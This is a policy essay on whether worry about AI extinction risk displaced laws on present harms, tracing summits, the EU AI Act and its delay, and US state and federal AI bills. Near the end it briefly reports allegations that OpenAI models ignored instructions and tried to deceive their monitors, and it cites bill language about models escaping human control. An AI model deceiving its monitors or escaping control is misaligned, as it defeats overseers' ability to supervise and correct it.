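The Paris summit's statement made work and the environment headline subjects and dropped loss of control. This shift toward present harms is what one would expect if attention to AI were a fixed quantity. However, the summit's most tangible result was investment. President Macron announced 109 billion euros, mostly private money, for AI in France. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and attacked excessive regulation. In the same week, the European Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposed liability law that would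 have helped victims of biased software.

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. The government explained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and covered too little about national security. Neither reason concerns existing harms such as discrimination.

The New Delhi text attracted more support, including from the United States, but it relied on voluntary measures. Nearly any government can endorse wider access to AI, because that does not oblige it to stop any harmful use. Attention moved away from existential risk between 2023 and early 2026, but the summits provide little evidence that this shift brought any protection to people harmed by AI.

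### From safety to security in Britain

Something similar happened to Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak's government launched at Bletchley to test advanced models. According to the chair's summary, its remit ran from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

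This was a real loss for work on bias, and officials had explicitly chosen to prioritize risks they considered more serious. It is better evidence for the distraction argument than anything in the declarations. The institute also kept working on the control of advanced AI, and five months later it launched the Alignment Project to fund more research on it.

But most of the new remit concerned people who misuse AI, and one can worry about that without believing in superintelligence. Fraud and child abuse images, which gained a dedicated team, are also present harms. The remit excluded freedom of speech as well as bias, which suggests that ministers also wanted to avoid a political argument about censorship. The government presented the change as a matter of national security and economic growth. "Safety" had covered both bias and loss of control, so dropping the word didn't automatically help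 the people who had complained that safety work focused too much on the future.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

After warnings about extinction returned to prominence in September 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera reported that two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight.

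Alerts about incidents could help with present harms as well as loss of control, if the signatories count a wrongful arrest as a serious incident. A UN framework would also include countries outside the G7 and the OECD. It is too early to tell whether either initiative will take time from other work. The Paris Call has much the same weakness as the earlier declarations, though its subject is closer to the one critics say governments take too seriously.

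### How the AI Act acquired a second layer

The AI Act is binding, so its text matters more than the wording of a declaration. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses and allow high-risk ones, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and assessing evidence for the police, subject to strict duties on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The same image recognition program might be exempt from these duties when sorting holiday photographs but subject to them when identifying suspects.

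This scheme suited programs with one purpose, but it was less clear how to apply it to a model like GPT-4, which can both rank job applicants and write poems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Council of member states and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to the proposal.

Supporters of the chapter relied partly on an argument about supply chains. Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on a large model, and the model ranks women below equally qualified men. If the law regulates only the tool, the small company is responsible for a fault it didn't create and may be unable to fix. In an April 2023 policy brief coordinated by the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and more than 50 other experts and organisations urged the EU to regulate general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which organised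 the pause letter, had campaigned for the same thing, although the two sides disagreed sharply about the risk of extinction.

Other supporters pointed to dangerous capabilities. Price notes that discussion of existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in her annual speech to the Parliament.

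The order of events suggests that the warnings affected the details of the chapter more than its existence. Member states had agreed on provisions for general-purpose AI in December 2022, before the pause letter. But negotiators created the stricter tier for models with "systemic risk" in the autumn of 2023, when talk of extinction was common. The Act's recital on systemic risk refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The phrase is one of the clearest traces of a superintelligence argument in any binding law, although a recital creates no duty by itself.

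Industry opposed the chapter on competitiveness grounds. Fortune (2023) reports that more than 150 executives signed a letter in June 2023 warning of "a critical productivity gap" with the United States. The signatories included the heads of Renault and Siemens, as well as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who is known for dismissing existential risk. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models, but the negotiators agreed on binding rules in December.

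### What the rules for capable models require

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some exceptions apply to open models. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
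- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetical operations. A chip that performed $10^{15}$ operations a second would take about 317 years to do this many, but 10,000 such chips working perfectly together would take less than 12 days. The amount of computation used to train a model is easier to check than how dangerous the model is. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not pose such risk.

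The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers much more than superintelligence. It includes large effects on public health, security and fundamental rights, and the recital mentions discrimination and disinformation. The code of practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance, is narrower. Signatories must treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also included large-scale discrimination, but the March 2025 draft moved it to a set of further risks for providers to consider.

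The episode in the AI Act's history that comes closest to what critics describe is the removal of discrimination, a present harm, from a list of systemic risks that still included loss of control. The reason was legal, since a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler programs also discriminate. The Act's rules on high-risk uses were supposed to deal with biased hiring and lending, so the change made it more important for those rules to take effect on time.

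### Who asked for the delay

They did not arrive on time. The EU postponed them through the "digital omnibus" on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. In December 2026 the timetable is as follows:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
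| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Both companies and governments pressed for a delay. American technology companies had been lobbying against the Act for some time, according to Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of ministers in June 2025, and that the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. A month later the heads of 46 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They complained in their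 letter, quoted in The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), that the law endangered "the development of European champions" and the use of AI in other industries.

The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* reports that the executives wanted to pause the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission at first refused a general postponement, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

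Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had become a guide for the Commission, then called for a narrower delay in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025). He wanted to pause the high-risk rules until people better understood their drawbacks, but thought the Act's first rules had caused no major complications and that codes of practice had clarified developers' responsibilities. His speech was about growth, energy prices and Europe's dependence on other powers. He compared AI to electricity and pointed out that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three.

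Two months later, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out the delay and other changes. The Commission wanted to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens, and estimated savings of 297 to 433 million euros. It also justified the delay on the grounds that companies still lacked technical standards for compliance and many member states had not appointed supervisory authorities.

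In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August. The European Parliament briefing reports that by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Without the delay to the high-risk rules, a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers might have spent a great deal on its own interpretation of the law and then had to start again. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) describes the industry's relief.

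The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and member states approved it on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. The new law took effect six days before the old deadline.

### What people lost and gained

The Commission argued that the proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the duties and the systems they covered would stay the same. This overlooks the people affected during the delay. According to National Law Review, the postponed rules cover employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A woman whom a biased program rejects in March 2027 will get no help from duties that begin that December.

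Some effects of the sixteen-month delay could last much longer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply can generally stay there without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. For example, a company could launch a recruitment tool in October 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without complying. Under the original date, the tool would have had to comply from launch. Public authorities have a separate deadline for the older systems they use.

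The omnibus also moved factory machinery out of the Act's full regime. The Commission must write comparable requirements for AI into the machinery rules by August 2028. Companies now have to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

Other parts of the same law strengthened protections against present harms. The ban on sexual deepfakes is new and applies from 2 December 2026. More companies may now process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in their systems. Clancy points out that customers also kept their right, from August 2026, to know when they are dealing with a chatbot.

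Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus for the opposite reason to most defenders of the AI Act. She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, and that the EU has postponed them without fixing them. If she is right, the EU may face another argument about delay when the new deadlines approach.

### Competitiveness or superintelligence?

None of the omnibus's 47 recitals gives superintelligence or catastrophic risk as a reason for the delay. The recital on dates lists missing standards, missing guidance, delays with national authorities and rising costs. Politicians often have reasons they leave out of a law, but the companies, ministers and advisers who publicly asked for this one also argued from cost and competitiveness. The Parliament and member states had both voted before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so neither event can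 explain the delay.

The executives warned about falling behind in "the global AI race", but they wanted lower costs and a larger share of the market, whereas superintelligence arguments about a race depend on the premise that the winner takes nearly everything. A defender of the distraction argument could still reply that competitiveness is really a superintelligence argument, since von der Leyen said in May 2025 that the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. But Draghi wanted regulators to judge models by their "demonstrated risks", which would leave little room for rules based on forecasts of superintelligence.

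The choice of rules to postpone is harder to explain away. The executives asked for a pause in both layers, but the EU delayed only the one that protects job applicants and borrowers. Concern about systemic risk may have helped save the rules on general-purpose models. But those rules had already begun to apply when the Commission proposed the omnibus, and most major developers had signed a code setting out how to comply. Companies that used AI for hiring had no comparable guidance. Even if concern about systemic risk helped save one set of rules, that would not mean it caused the delay to the other. The case for delaying the high-risk rules would have been just as strong without the systemic-risk tier.

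The systemic-risk rules could also have contributed less directly. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees much of the Act, helped experts finish the code of practice in July 2025. The Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. If the same officials had to do both jobs, work on the most capable models may have delayed the guidelines for systems such as hiring software. This could explain only part of the problem, since independent bodies write the standards and member states appoint their own authorities. Staffing records from 2024 and 2025 would show how many people the AI Office assigned to each task and whether it moved anyone from the guidelines to the code.

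## Case study: American AI legislation

American legislators have mostly written separate laws for risky uses of AI and for capable models, whereas the EU put both sets of rules into one law and then postponed those on risky uses. The separation makes it easier to see whether one kind of law has grown at the other's expense. The states have passed nearly all of these laws. Congress has argued mainly about pre-emption, in which federal law cancels or bars state laws on the same subject. A federal law on the most capable models that cancelled state laws on hiring software would be the most direct form of displacement.

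### State laws on catastrophic risk

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings.

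Critics of superintelligence arguments say much the same. Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous month, including several on deepfakes. SB 1047 therefore didn't stop legislators from acting on present harms, though it took up some of their time.

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about such risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker. Illinois has since passed a law that adds compulsory audits.

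These laws require little of AI companies. Elon Musk often warns about superintelligence, but his company xAI complied with SB 53 by describing its precautions only in cursory, general terms (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). In Illinois, companies will pay their own auditors, and the law sets only vague standards for the audits. Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk at LawAI, expects auditors to compete for customers by causing them the least trouble.

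### Laws on present harms

Laws on present harms cover many more subjects:

| Subject | Example | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Federal Take It Down Act (2025) | Platforms must remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Chatbots and children | California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots need a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must remind children that they are talking to a machine |
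| Hiring | Illinois HB 3773 (2024) | Employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers when they use it |
| Health insurance | California SB 1120 (2024) | A qualified professional, not software alone, must decide whether treatment is medically necessary |
| Layoffs | Connecticut's CART Act | Employers who give formal notice of layoffs must say whether AI was involved |

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's rule took effect on 1 October 2026. A Colorado law on AI in health care took effect in August, according to *Dozens of New Colorado Laws Went Into Effect Yesterday* (Wilson, 2026). Congress has passed a law on deepfakes but none on catastrophic risk from AI models.

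The best evidence of displacement in California is from autumn 2025, when Newsom vetoed two other AI bills two weeks after signing SB 53. One would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, and the other would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots. A critic could say that the governor took credit for regulating AI by signing the law that cost companies least. But the legislature had passed all three bills, and Newsom signed SB 243 on the same day as the vetoes. He said that the workplace bill was too broad and that the chatbot bill might keep children from using such products at all. Business groups had lobbied against both bills and would have had the same reasons to do so without SB 53.

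### How many laws of each kind

State legislatures were passing AI laws quickly before any passed one on catastrophic risk. Migineishvili and colleagues cite one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. Only two well-known laws from that year, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are mainly about catastrophic risk from the largest models. Even if each replaced a law on some other AI problem, the loss would be about 2 per cent of the year's measures.

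Some of the remaining 98 or so measures set up study committees or encourage state agencies to use AI, so not all of them protect against present harms. Counting them also gives a narrow law on election deepfakes the same weight as Colorado's act, which covered jobs, loans, housing and much else. By summer 2026, at least three states had laws on catastrophic risk and many more had laws on present harms, but no known tally for that year divides state laws into the two kinds.

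A state legislature can evidently pass laws on both catastrophic risk and near-term harms, whatever it would have passed otherwise. California and Illinois, two of the states with laws on catastrophic risk, also have some of the best-known laws on chatbots and on the use of AI in insurance and hiring.

### Who asked Colorado to wait

Colorado passed the country's broadest law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. The law was supposed to take effect in February 2026, but it has been delayed twice, repealed and challenged in court.

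When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he worried about its effect on the state's technology industry, asked legislators to improve it before it took effect, and said he would prefer a national approach. In May 2025 Polis, the state's attorney general, the mayor of Denver and three of Colorado's members of Congress asked for a delay until January 2027 to allow time for revisions. Technology companies and other businesses also wanted a delay because of the cost of complying. Consumer groups and unions wanted to keep the protections. In August the legislature postponed the act to June 2026, after negotiators failed to agree on how to divide liability between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them.

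The legislature then replaced the act before it applied. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the repeal to 14 May 2026 and gives the new deadline as 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original. Competition Policy International's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) views the new law favourably and describes it as aimed more at the results of AI systems than at the technology.

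Businesses asked for more changes in the autumn. Technology companies, banks and others told the attorney general that his proposed rules might conflict with existing law and left too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Mills reports that enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit xAI filed against the original act in April 2026.

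The people who asked for delay talked about cost, liability and time, as European companies did when they lobbied against the AI Act. Arguments about superintelligence played no visible part. xAI's lawsuit fits the critics' charge of insincerity better than most of the evidence they cite, because Musk warns about the dangers of superintelligence while his company fights a law against discrimination. But the lawsuit doesn't show that his warnings helped the company fight the law.

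### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states to comply. Laws that apply to everybody, such as those against fraud, would have survived. Bullock says the moratorium would have pre-empted all other state AI laws and replaced them with "essentially nothing". Colorado's act, Illinois's hiring law and any successor to SB 1047 would have been unenforceable.

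Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters argued that conflicting state rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and help China catch up. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, child-safety groups and musicians, as well as organisations worried about catastrophic risk. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

People worried about superintelligence and people worried about present harms both opposed the moratorium because it threatened laws addressing either concern. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued publicly that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban. He based his argument on a forecast of very powerful AI, but rejecting the ban would also protect state laws on hiring and deepfakes. Concern about present harms probably influenced the vote more. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians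 from imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it, saying that states had to be able to protect children and artists until Congress did.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump tried again by executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would pre-empt state rules except on certain subjects, including child safety.

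An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage a state from passing or enforcing one. The order presented AI as a race against America's adversaries. Its main example of what was wrong with state regulation was Colorado's act, a law on a present harm. The order claimed that the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. Part of the objection was to anti-discrimination rules themselves, which many conservatives had opposed long before anyone applied them to software.

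The order didn't stop states from passing AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed its law on audits the following year.

### The race premise

President Trump used the race premise, that whoever builds superintelligence first wins, in his speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he also rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". Xinhua is Chinese state media, but *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, reports the same message that the United States would keep racing for leadership.

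Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, who head leading AI laboratories, were on their way to the UN that week to ask for the oversight Trump had just rejected. Both sides expected AI to become enormously powerful, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether it needed common rules.

The race premise justifies pre-empting state laws only if those laws slow American developers down and the lost time could decide the race. This is at least possible for a law that makes laboratories wait for approval before they release a model. It is hard to believe for a rule about how an employer in Chicago screens job applicants, which has almost no effect on how fast a laboratory in San Francisco trains its next system. The premise would therefore justify pre-empting some laws on the development of frontier models and leaving most laws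 on present harms in place.

Supporters of pre-emption also have arguments that don't depend on a race. A 2025 bill on congress.wiki cites uncertainty from one state to the next and the burden on small businesses, and recommends that any pre-emption be clear and limited in time. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier made the constitutional argument that the country's founders had settled the question when they replaced the Articles of Confederation, which gave the states far more independence, with the Constitution. In his own testimony, Adam Thierer cited work on the limits of a state's power to regulate AI beyond its borders.

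A company that sells the same hiring tool in 20 states may well face real costs from complying with 20 sets of rules. Those costs are a reason to adopt a national rule on hiring tools, but the moratorium would have left these tools with no AI-specific rules.

### A bargain in Congress

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to submit to audits. In return, it would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

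Bullock describes this as a trade. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted real federal oversight, and Trahan, who had favoured stronger oversight, accepted broad pre-emption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill. The draft is probably the closest Congress has come to the displacement that critics worry about, since fear of a powerful model led a legislator to give up state powers that might also have protected people from present harms.

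How much the states would have lost is uncertain. Some commentators thought the draft would pre-empt only the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Bullock doubted that a court would read it so narrowly. For example, the draft defined development to include testing a model against safety thresholds before release, so it might have pre-empted a state law that required developers to check a medical model for racial bias before selling it.

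Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists unions and consumer advocates among the draft's opponents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considered the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but said Congress should not pass it as written because the pre-emption was too broad. He thought most of the AI safety community, and other opponents such as child-safety advocates, would support the draft or drop their objections if it clearly cancelled only the state laws it replaced.

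### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, is much closer to that description. It is now the main AI safety bill before Congress, although it is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

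The largest developers would have to hire federally licensed auditors, who would report at least every six months. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Violating such an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

Auditors would have to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". This standard puts the expected-value argument into law, but it also lets developers count the promised benefits of superintelligence in a model's favor. If a company can persuade an auditor that its next model will probably cure cancer, the model might pass despite a considerable risk of disaster.

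*The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. Its summary cites laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of the laws it targets. Under the bill's text, states could still regulate how businesses use AI, including through civil rights and consumer protection law, and could keep laws that protect children and rules for their own agencies. Illinois's hiring law and California's chatbot law would therefore survive.

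The clause on incident reporting is more loosely worded than the other two. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a serious failure of a safety measure, and it defines a developer as anyone who builds a model, however small. Suppose a state required chatbot companies to report every case in which a chatbot encouraged suicide. The rule would survive for users under 18, because the bill protects laws about children, but a company might argue that the bill pre-empted it for adults. A court could reject that argument, since the clause has "frontier AI" in its heading and the sponsors describe it as a rule about catastrophic risk. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "catastrophic".

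Supporters want a single standard. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him promising that America would remain "the global leader in AI". This is a mild form of the race argument, which Obernolte combines with binding rules. One drawback for the states is that the pre-emption has no end date, whereas the June draft would have ended it after three years.

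The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave states more of their power than the June draft, which helps efforts to address present harms and is what opponents of both kinds had asked for. But it omits the draft's sections on teaching schoolchildren about AI and collecting better data on its effects on jobs, which may hurt those efforts. Congress may pass those sections separately. If it passes only the FRONTIER Act, it will have kept the provisions on catastrophic risk and dropped those on schools and jobs.

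### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill reflected proposals the company had been making since June and called them "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The draft's pre-emption resembles that of the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that it would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. The main differences concern how the government could stop a dangerous model:

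| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register with the Commerce Department, without a licence |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to later review by a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |
| State laws on frontier safety | Pre-empted | Pre-empted, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

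People worried about catastrophic risk were the angriest. In Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on the market. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But he prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

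Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. In June the administration used export controls to stop the company from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock takes no side on whether that decision was wise but criticises the lack of due process. Requiring the government to go to court would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also delay justified ones.

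Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to become law. Mowshowitz objected that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what it contains, and that others will treat it as a starting point for compromise.

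The state laws at risk in this dispute were mostly the ones that superintelligence arguments had helped to produce. Under Anthropic's draft, Illinois might have lost its audits of frontier models, but a worker there who was rejected by a hiring program would have kept the same rights.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, using law much older than AI. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and deceiving people about its safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Public nuisance means endangering or interfering with the public at large, and American states and cities have used it against makers of lead paint and opioids. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

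The case resembles an ordinary carelessness claim. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. A court could agree without deciding whether anyone will ever build a superintelligence. But some of the evidence concerns behaviour that people in AI safety have long warned about. Bonta says OpenAI's models ignored instructions and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them, and he cites the company's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

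OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the break-in. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". That number could support either side, since it suggests both that the problem is common and that OpenAI should have expected it.

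Pre-emption could affect even a case like this. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include nuisance law. Its rule that only the Secretary of Commerce may restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe applies to federal officials, not to states. Anthropic's draft goes further, and Calvin thinks it would probably make court orders restricting frontier models harder to get than they are now. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, California might still be able to recover OpenAI's profits but find it harder to have a dangerous model suspended.
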